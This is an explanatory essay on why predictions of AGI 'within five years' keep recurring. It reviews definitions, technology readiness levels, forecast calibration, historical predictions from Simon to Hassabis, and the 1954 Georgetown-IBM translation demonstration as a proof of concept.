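# Why "within five years" claims about artificial general intelligence recur, and how to tell a proof of concept from a general-purpose system

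## What a five-year claim says, and what a demonstration shows

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers define it differently and have no agreed test for it. Since the 1950s, people who build or follow AI systems have predicted that machines of roughly this kind were a few years away, often shortly after a striking demonstration. A five-year claim is a public prediction that AGI, or something close to it, will arrive within about five years.

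A current example comes from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that he expected AGI within two to three years, having said three to five earlier in the year. Mint also published the interview, as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

### The parts of a claim

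A claim that artificial general intelligence will arrive within five years has five parts: a target, a date, a probability, some evidence, and a speaker. Speakers often leave out one or two of them.

Hassabis's target is a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. In a transcript from Davos in January 2026, he includes in that range the ability to produce a new theory of physics, found a new genre of art, and control a body as elite athletes do (discussed by the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). He has also suggested a test in which a model is trained on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*).

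Other definitions are less demanding. OpenAI's charter describes systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked, lists this definition with seven others. It notes that the charter's definition leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Another definition on the list, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten domains, including reasoning and memory. A system could do most office work without being able to produce a new theory of physics. OpenAI could then announce AGI and Hassabis could deny it, even if they agreed on all the facts about the system.

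In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, disagreed with both. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, he doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

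People who agree on what AGI is can still disagree about when it will arrive. Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition and concludes from it that AGI will not come this decade. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

A forecast date also needs a clearly defined event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it widely, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. These stages can be decades apart. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, although software spreads much faster than electric motors did. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects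 no major effect on employment before 2045 could therefore both be right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi discusses this problem under the heading "Time Until What?" The forecasts he reviews include one for AI that automates all AI research and one for AI that can do every digital task.

Most readers get the date secondhand. *World approaching a 'Threshold Moment' in AI with Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), in The New Indian Express, reported from a summit in New Delhi that Hassabis expected AGI potentially within five years, while Hindustan Times reported from the same summit that he expected it in five to ten.

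Speakers leave the probability vague more often than any other part of the claim. On the 20VC podcast, Hassabis saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. One listener may take that to mean 60% and another 90%. Legg gives numbers. In September 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, and Inc. Russia reports that he raised it to 65% that November amid a run of scientific results. But "by 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and the second reading gives a September 2026 forecast almost twice as much time. Judging by the name, minimal AGI is also a lower bar than the one Hassabis sets, so his claim is much bolder even though the two men name nearly the same year.

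Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) traces part of Hassabis's growing confidence to agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for an instruction at each step. In May 2026 he described them as essentially a practice run for AGI. He also lists what is missing: systems that keep learning after their release, better memory, sounder reasoning and more consistency. The list is useful because anyone can later check whether a gap has closed. But progress with agents bears much more directly on OpenAI's target than on his own, because an agent that books a holiday or repairs a program gives little indication of whether its successor could discover relativity.

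Hassabis is well placed to judge how close AGI is, but he also has a stake in the answer. He shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and he can see models that outsiders cannot. In August 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, moved him from chief executive of Google DeepMind to its chair and made him Alphabet's chief scientist. Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* reports that he cited the closeness of AGI as the reason for the change, at a time when investors worried that Google was falling behind its rivals. He has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language so that governments, economists and the public would take the technology more seriously. None of this makes his claim false, but it does mean the claim is not disinterested.

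### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from the word "general", and the phrase "general-purpose" has at least three meanings in current use.

In everyday technical speech, a general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task, such as a chatbot that translates letters, writes programs and explains tax forms. Hassabis used the phrase this way in New Delhi when he spoke of "general-purpose, foundational model systems" that were improving almost weekly. He was describing products already on sale, and in the same speech he said AGI was some years away.

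The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, legally defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. Companies that supply such models have legal duties, including documentation. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. It doesn't compare models with human ability, so meeting it is not evidence of AGI.

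The most demanding meaning is human-level ability in every area. Hassabis had this in mind when he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that an AGI should behave consistently and robustly on all cognitive tasks. He described current systems as "jagged intelligences" that can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone words the question in a certain way. Such a system is clearly general-purpose in the everyday sense, but it clearly lacks human-level ability in every area.

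The most useful definition of a general-purpose system, for contrast with a prototype, falls somewhere between the everyday and the human-level meanings. It is a single system that does a wide range of tasks without being rebuilt for each, including tasks that its builders did not prepare it for and that nobody chose in advance to suit it. It need not equal a person at everything.

### From proof of concept to proven system

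A proof of concept is a working demonstration that something can be done at all, under conditions its builders chose. NASA uses a nine-step scale to describe how far such a demonstration is from a finished product. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* describes the steps separately for hardware and software, and the table below condenses the software version.

| Level | State of the software | Evidence that completes the level |
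|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific knowledge of its basic properties | A peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | A practical use in view, still speculative; experiments on synthetic data | A written case for feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proof of concept: limited functions, in separate components | Results that bear out predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Critical components working together in a laboratory | Tests that agree with predictions; a definition of the relevant environment |
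| 5 | A complete system, end to end, in that relevant environment | Tests that agree with predictions; a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | A prototype working on realistic problems at full scale | Tests that agree with predictions |
| 7 | A prototype with all key functions, on operational equipment, with most bugs gone | Tests that agree with predictions |
| 8 | The finished system, thoroughly debugged and documented | Tests that verify predictions |
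| 9 | The system in real operation, with engineers supporting it | Documented results from an actual mission |

A proof of concept therefore belongs at level 3, and a system proven in use at level 9. Even the step to level 4 is substantial. John C. Mankins of NASA explained in a 1995 white paper, excerpted by the National Academies Press, that engineers at this level have to establish that the "pieces" will work together. His example is a new method of flight control, which engineers might test before anything has flown, partly on a computer and partly on a laboratory bench, with simulated signals from a vehicle.

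Other organisations have adapted the scale to their own products. The US Government Accountability Office's *Appendix VIII* describes level 9 as technology that is part of a product and operates successfully in its intended environment, a description that applies well beyond spaceflight.

Applying the scale to AI takes some care. NASA grades a technology against a mission, so its engineers can specify the intended environment. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and it may be at level 9 for one and level 3 for another. An average of the two would mean very little. The levels are also ordered without any estimate of the time between them, so an engineer can't tell from the scale whether a system at level 3 is two years from level 9 or twenty.

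A recent demonstration shows why these distinctions matter. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check each step of an argument. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks, and according to Inc. Russia the proof passed all the main ones. Mathematicians still had to work through the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised it.

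Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, reacted by announcing that "undeniable superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. El Cronista reported the exchange in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

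If the proof stands, it is a finished piece of mathematics, not a mock-up. But it shows only that the system helped an expert solve one problem, in a field where software can catch every error. Physics, chemistry and biology mostly lack that kind of check, because their results depend on experiments that AI cannot speed up. Musk's conclusion needs evidence of success across many kinds of tasks, which a single proof cannot provide, however hard the problem was. LeCun's reply about driving has more force if general intelligence is defined to include physical skill, as Hassabis defines it, than if it covers only cognitive work.

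### Horizon, calibration, and two ways to forecast

The prediction horizon is the number of years between the day someone makes a prediction and the predicted date. For Hassabis's statement of October 2026, it is two to three years. If the date stays the same, the horizon shrinks as time passes. In 2010, Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years, which points to 2030. If he keeps to that date, his horizon is ten years in 2020 and four in 2026. A forecaster who says "within five years" in 2010, 2015 and 2020 keeps the horizon fixed but moves the date from 2015 to 2025.

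Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose she makes 100 predictions, and gives 50 of them a 20% chance, 30 a 60% chance and 20 a 90% chance. If she is well calibrated, about 10 of the predictions at 20% will come true, along with about 18 of those at 60% and 18 of those at 90%. If only 11 of the 20 predictions at 90% come true, she is overconfident when she feels sure. Skilled forecasters also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. In the well-calibrated case, 46 of the 100 events occur, so a colleague who gave every event a 46% chance would be calibrated too, but those forecasts wouldn't show which events were more likely.

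Calibration is hard to check for AGI forecasts because, under any one definition, AGI arrives once or not at all. If 2028 passes without it, that will not refute Legg's 65% estimate, since he left a 35% chance of that outcome. Measuring calibration requires a collection of forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues find that the field has no such collection for AGI. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a strong record on resolved questions, but, as Sarma and colleagues point out, accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

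Forecasters who take the inside view reason from the details of the project at hand, as Hassabis does when he weighs the progress of agents against the abilities still missing. Those who take the outside view reason from how similar projects turned out, which here means the earlier occasions when informed people said that human-level machines were close. There have been many in seventy years, which raises the questions of why people keep making five-year claims and what evidence would make one credible.

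## The record of public predictions

Judging new AGI forecasts by how earlier ones turned out requires an accurate record, and the popular record contains errors. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the Open Philanthropy Project, read several histories of AI and traced many famous predictions to their original texts. He places the peak of optimism about human-level machines between 1956 and 1973. Most of the well-known predictions from those years allowed a decade or more, and some gave no date. A journalist may have invented the one that most resembles a modern five-year claim.

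### What the founders of the field predicted

In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon predicted that ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that forecast very wrong, but add that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time because some of the organisers had already built working computers or programming languages. The proposal set no date for a human-level machine, so it is weak evidence about how people predict when AGI will arrive.

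Herbert Simon, another pioneer of the field, said in a 1957 talk that machines already existed that could think, learn and create. He said that in "a visible future" the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no year for this, but he predicted two narrower achievements within ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value.

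In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* dates the sentence to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in flexible physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services.

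That doubt may go too far, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. If a machine is a hundred times better than a person at bookkeeping but only twice as good at nursing, and there are not enough machines to do everything, it makes sense to use the machine for bookkeeping and the person for nursing. Simon could therefore believe, without contradiction, that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still hold some of them. On this reading, he made a strong claim about what machines could do and a much weaker one about employment.

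The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast for machine intelligence several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if anyone managed to build one within a century, would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 as the year when machines would design better machines and take over the hardest problems of science, at a cost of $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", far beyond any human in every intellectual activity, would appear before the century ended. By 1970 he expected one in 1994, give or take ten years.

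In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky wrote cautiously that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016, but the prediction is hard to fault because he wrote "may". In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

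Other experts disagreed with them at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected adult human-level machines to take more than 50 years. Muehlhauser also notes that the great majority of early AI publications did not predict the pace of progress, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write down a prediction.

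### The disputed quotation of 1970

In November 1970 Life magazine published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach's article about a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", which would then educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this timetable wishful and commonly said they needed 15 years.

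Minsky denied having said it. The historian Pamela McCorduck reports that he wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser, who gathers these accounts, also lists factual errors in the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could travel around the moon for months without direction from Earth, but according to the historian Daniel Crevier, it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the team was changing computer systems during the visit and never showed Darrach a demonstration.

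Minsky recalled that in 1970 he shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but this is unconfirmed too. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981, and the earliest similar remark he found by McCarthy dates from 1977. In 2016, Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. The quotation is therefore poor evidence either way, and the 1967 passage, which Minsky wrote himself, is a better example of his early optimism.

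Without the Life quotation, the founders' record contains little that resembles a five-year claim about AGI. The closest is a second-hand account by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

The AI boom of the early 1980s also supplies few examples. Companies were investing in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about these commercial products. The main collection of AI predictions contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated computer power to the level of the brain and had little to do with expert systems.

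### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these statements, 95 gave some indication of when AI with abilities comparable to a human's would arrive.

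Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. When a speaker gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. When a speaker gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year, and for a survey he took the median expert's answer. Some speakers dated only partial AI or only superhuman AI, and he used those dates unchanged. The method requires judgement, because a person who says "within five years" in 2026 may mean a deadline of 2031 or a range from 2026 to 2031, which the rule converts to 2028.

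The predictions most often put AI about two decades away. Of the 62 by experts, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). But the dates varied widely. Armstrong and colleagues give a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding dates after 2100.

Armstrong and Sotala infer that experts and non-experts may arrive at their dates through similar psychological processes. They expected experts to forecast AGI badly, because people develop good judgement on tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and this task does neither. The inference is reasonable, but the sample is too small to establish that the two groups are equal. With only 33 non-experts, chance alone could easily shift their share by eight or nine percentage points.

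A popular explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is soon enough to make a speaker's work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove the speaker wrong before their career ends. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they record the predicted dates and not the speakers' motives.

Another popular explanation is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the speaker's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the speaker's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later re-analysis, found a correlation of −0.017 between a speaker's age and the predicted number of years until AI. If people fitted AI into their own lifetimes, older speakers would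 predict markedly shorter waits, and the correlation would be clearly negative. These data offer little support for the law.

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, had first cleaned the collection by removing survey summaries, duplicates, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and statements that did not seem to concern general AI. Its researchers also added some missing predictions and ended with 65. They recorded when each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and when it implied the opposite, rather than a single "median" year. They thought independent readings of the same statements were useful, and noted that either method could mislead. For example, Armstrong's rule can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the two speakers probably mean much the same thing.

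The re-analysis supports part of the folklore, in that the earliest forecasters do seem to have been unusually optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 gave horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of all six doing so would be one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%. Later predictions show much less of a trend, with similar horizons before and after 2000.

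Armstrong and Sotala's most discouraging result concerns 15 predictions that had already failed. Their horizons looked much like those of the whole collection, which suggested that newer predictions might share the faults of the old ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* disputes this reasoning. Suppose that speakers in 1990 and in 2010 behave identically, half of them predicting AI in 10 years and half in 40. By 2012 only the 10-year predictions from 1990 have failed, so every failed prediction has a short horizon, compared with half of the whole collection. If speakers' behavior has not changed, failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the rest. A close match suggests that earlier and later speakers differed, though 15 cases are too few to show by how much.

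A more basic problem is who is in the collection. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts and found that three groups account for about 70% of them:

- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists.
- 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s.
- 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and MIRI also paid for the search that produced the collection. The searchers may have just found the people closest to them. The cluster around twenty years is good evidence about these groups, but it doesn't establish a general rule that AI is always twenty years away. Neither analysis reports separately on horizons of five years or less, so neither measures how common five-year claims have been.

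### Testing for a receding date

Anyone with a series of dated predictions can test the complaint that AGI is always a few years off, because it is a claim about how predicted dates move over time. They can plot the date of each prediction on the horizontal axis and the date it gives for AGI on the vertical axis. The slope of the line through these points is the number of years the predicted date moves for each year that passes.

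A forecaster who predicts in 2010 that AGI will arrive in 2015, and in 2020 that it will arrive in 2025, has moved her date by ten years in ten years. Her slope is one, and her horizon stays at five years. If she predicts 2030 both times, her slope is zero and her horizon shrinks from 20 years to 10. In general, the horizon changes by the slope minus one for each year that passes. A slope above one means that AGI is getting further away by her estimate, and a negative slope means that she has moved her predicted date earlier.

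The table applies the test to five people. Several of the recent statements come from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection in which she also scores older predictions.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Date predicted | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | About 1979 | 20 |
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| Good | 1970 | About 1994 | 24 |
| Shane Legg | End of 2011 | 2028 | 16 |
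| Legg | 2023 | 2028 | 5 |
| Legg | 2025 | 2028 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | May 2022 | 2029 | 7 |
| Musk | November 2023 | About 2026 | 3 |
| Musk | 2024 | 2025 | 1 |
| Musk | 2025 | 2026 at the latest | 1 |
| Victor Taelin, programmer | 2024 | End of 2025 | 1 |
| Taelin | 2025 | 2026 | 1 |
| Demis Hassabis | 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | 3 to 5 |
| Hassabis | Earlier in 2026 | 2029 to 2031 | 3 to 5 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 2 to 3 |

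Good's three dates give a slope of about 1.5, so his machine receded faster than the years passed. Taelin's slope is exactly one.

Legg's median forecast for AGI, the date by which he gave it even odds, moved by only about a year in twelve years. His 2011 forecast was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its mean was 2028 and its mode, the single likeliest year, was 2025. The median of a log-normal curve is the cube root of the mean squared times the mode. Counting from the end of 2011, the mean is 16 years and the mode 13, so the median is the cube root of 16 × 16 × 13, or about 15 years, which falls around 2027. Twelve years after the post, he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI in Just 5 Years*.

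Legg's target may have changed more than his date. In 2011 he was predicting roughly human-level AGI. More recently, AIgazine reports, he has applied the 50% chance by 2028 to "minimal AGI". If minimal AGI is easier to reach, then by keeping the same date he has postponed the original target, and the slope for that target would be above zero. A plot of predicted dates can show whether AGI keeps being postponed only if the definition of AGI stays the same.

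Between 2022 and 2024, Musk moved his predicted date four years earlier. His target changed from AGI to AI smarter than any single human, which is, if anything, more demanding. Since then he has mostly said "next year". In 2025 he said superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

Hassabis's statements don't clearly show whether his predicted date is receding. He kept a horizon of three to five years from 2025 into 2026, so the date moved one year later with each year that passed (a slope of one). By October 2026 he had cut the horizon to two to three years. Its midpoint fell by a year and a half in less than ten months, so his date moved earlier by at least eight months. But newspapers reporting on his appearance in New Delhi gave both "within five years" and "five to ten years", and those two versions differ by more than his forecasts moved. Identifying a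 trend would take several more years of statements about the same target, preferably with transcripts.

A group's predicted date can move later as new people join, even if no forecaster changes their own. In AI Impacts' collection, the correlation between the year of a prediction and its horizon (the number of years until the predicted date) is only 0.13, which is consistent with a rolling horizon for the group. This could happen if newcomers to the subject tend to say "twenty years" while people like Legg keep their original forecasts.

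A slope of one can also come from sound reasoning. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI requires one breakthrough, with a 13% chance of it in any given year. The chance of five years without it is 0.87 to the fifth power, or about one half, so she should give AGI even odds within five years. If a year passes without the breakthrough, she should give the same odds for the next five years. But if her 13% is right, the chance of fifteen years without a breakthrough is only about one in eight, so by then she has good reason to lower her estimate.

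### Claims whose date has passed

An expired claim is false if the predicted event still has not happened, late if the event missed its date but happened afterwards or came close, and unscorable if the claim's wording gives no way to decide. A false claim becomes late if the event eventually occurs, so the verdicts below can change.

| Claim | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Late by 30 years |
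| Simon, 1957: machines will match the range of the human mind in a "visible future" | No date | No deadline to check | Unscorable |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a person can | 1980 | No machine could | False |
| Good, 1962: machines will design better machines and take over the hardest science | 1978 | Nothing of the kind happened | False |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | The 1990s, counting 25 to 30 years | Most abilities remained out of reach | False on its date |
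| Taelin, 2024: his company will have AGI, able to prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he can | End of 2025 | It did not | False |
| A user of X, 2025: the AI agent Manus will replace half of all white-collar jobs | Six months later | It did not | False |
| The commentator teortaxesTex, 2024: a model as good as OpenAI's o3 will run in 256 gigabytes of memory | Third quarter of 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 scored about as well in the fourth quarter | Late by a few months |

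Two earlier five-year claims, about machine translation in 1954 and about radiologists in 2016, concerned particular kinds of work and not AGI.

In 2024, Musk predicted that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor scores this as mostly false but adds that it is difficult to judge because current systems have uneven abilities. The word "smarter" does not specify how to weigh a system's strengths against its failures. Taelin's claim was much easier to score because he had chosen a specific skill and a specific person for the comparison.

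Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known recent claim to miss its date. In March 2025 he predicted that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". Taylor judges the claim by the later date, September 2025, and scores it as false in the relevant sense, remarking that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

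By Anthropic's own count, AI was approaching Amodei's figure at his company about eight months after his deadline. His claim was therefore much closer to the truth there than it looked in September 2025. The count does not show whether the claim has come true for programmers in general. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and Anthropic probably uses its own tools more heavily than most firms do. The count also does not measure how much work people still do in deciding what to build and checking the result.

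Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on its details. In 2024 Aidan McLau, a commentator on AI, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. If the proof holds up, a looser prediction that any AI system would solve one in 2025 would have been less than a year late, but McLau's prediction would still be false.

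Several more predictions have deadlines between 2026 and 2028. In 2025 David Patterson, another forecaster in Taylor's collection, said there was "zero chance" that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026, and defined it as AI that could do all jobs. Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and the ability to work on complex tasks for days or weeks. Amodei thought it quite likely that systems "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would arrive within two to three years, which means 2027 or 2028.

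Musk's deadline of "next year for sure" also expires at the end of 2026. He had defined superintelligence as being smarter than any human at anything, and in November 2026 he declared that it had arrived. By that definition, one task that some person still does better would refute him, and LeCun's example of driving in all conditions is a candidate.

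## From a working demonstration to a date

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated about 60 Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who had planned the demonstration with IBM, forecast that machine translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence". He was predicting a single skill, not AGI, but like many later forecasters he reasoned from a demonstration to a date. His colleagues published the program's rules, so readers can check how far the demonstration supported the forecast.

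### Six rules and 250 vocabulary items

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs the event from newspaper reports and the builders' papers. Dostert went to a 1952 conference on machine translation as a sceptic and came back convinced that the field needed a practical demonstration. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, worked out the translation rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM turned them into a program for the IBM 701 computer. The vocabulary held 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately.

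An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences. Most were about organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes." Reporters preferred to quote the roughly 20 sentences on other subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

Each Russian item in the machine's glossary had one or two English translations and three code positions, some of them blank. One code named the rule to apply, and the others were clues for the rules attached to neighbouring items. In plain terms, the rules were:

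1. Swap the order of two neighbouring words, as when the Russian *gyeneral mayor* becomes "major general".
2. Choose between two translations by checking the item that follows.
3. Choose by checking the item before, and in some cases swap the order.
4. Choose by checking the item before, and keep the order.
5. Choose by checking the item that follows, for instance between "relation" and "the relation".
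6. Print the first translation and keep the order.

The table follows one of the reporters' favourite sentences through these rules.

| Russian item | English in the glossary | What the program does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *vyelyichyina* | magnitude | Rule 6 | magnitude |
| *ugl-* | coal / angle | Rule 2: the next item has code 222, so it takes the second translation | angle |
| *-a* | of / (nothing) | Rule 3: the item before lacks code 23, so it takes the first and moves it in front | of angle |
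| *opryedyelyayetsya* | is determined | Rule 6 | is determined |
| *otnoshyenyi-* | relation / the relation | Rule 5: the next word has code 25, so it takes the second | the relation |
| *-yem* | by / (nothing) | Rule 3: no code 23, so it takes the first and moves it in front | by the relation |
| *dlyin-* and *-i* | length; of | Rules 6 and 3 | of length |
| *dug-* and *-i* | arc; of | Rules 6 and 3 | of arc |
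| *k* | to / for | Rule 2: the next item has code 221, so it takes the first | to |
| *radyius-* | radius | Rule 6 | radius |
| *-u* | to / (nothing) | Rule 3: *k* has code 23, so it takes the second | (nothing) |

The result is "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." Some of this is sound linguistics. The Russian words for angle and coal share the stem *ugl-* in this form, and the ending tells them apart. Russian also marks "to" twice in the last phrase, once with *k* and once with the ending *-u*, and rule 3 stops the program from printing "to" twice.

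Other successes came from the way the builders had filled the glossary. Garvin later explained in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* that some correct choices would have needed rules that the program lacked. In those cases the glossary contained a translation that suited the test sentences. A Russian case ending can correspond to several English prepositions, but it was given one fixed preposition or none. According to Hutchins, the sentences also included no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person.

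Hutchins does not think this makes the demonstration a fraud. The program did run, and it could have translated more chemistry sentences with the same patterns if someone had added the words. The sentences on other subjects depended on entries the builders had designed for the demonstration. He concludes that the program was not even a prototype, which would place it at about level 3 on NASA's scale, proof of concept.

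### What unseen text would have exposed

The builders could have found these limits by testing the program on Russian text they had not seen when they wrote the rules, such as a page from a chemistry journal. Many words would have been missing from the glossary, which is a minor failing because a typist can add them. But adding words does not help with constructions that the rules cannot handle. For example, the glossary offered "to" and "for" as translations of *k*, and rule 2 could choose only between those two, but *k vecheru* means "by evening". If the Russian for "evening" had been added, the program would still have printed "to evening" or "for evening".

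Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had organised the 1952 conference, proposed a test of this kind a few years later. By then, one of the research teams at Georgetown claimed that fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian was attainable in the near future. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) offered to find printed Russian sentences that this team's program, or any rival's, would turn into gibberish or, worse, into sensible English with the wrong meaning.

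Dostert's forecast assumed that the method would keep working and become more efficient. The New York Herald Tribune reported an estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration used six rules for 250 items, or about 42 items per rule, while the estimate implies 200 words per rule, nearly five times as many. The comparison is rough, because an item could be only part of a word, and Hutchins is unsure whether the newspaper printed Dostert's own words.

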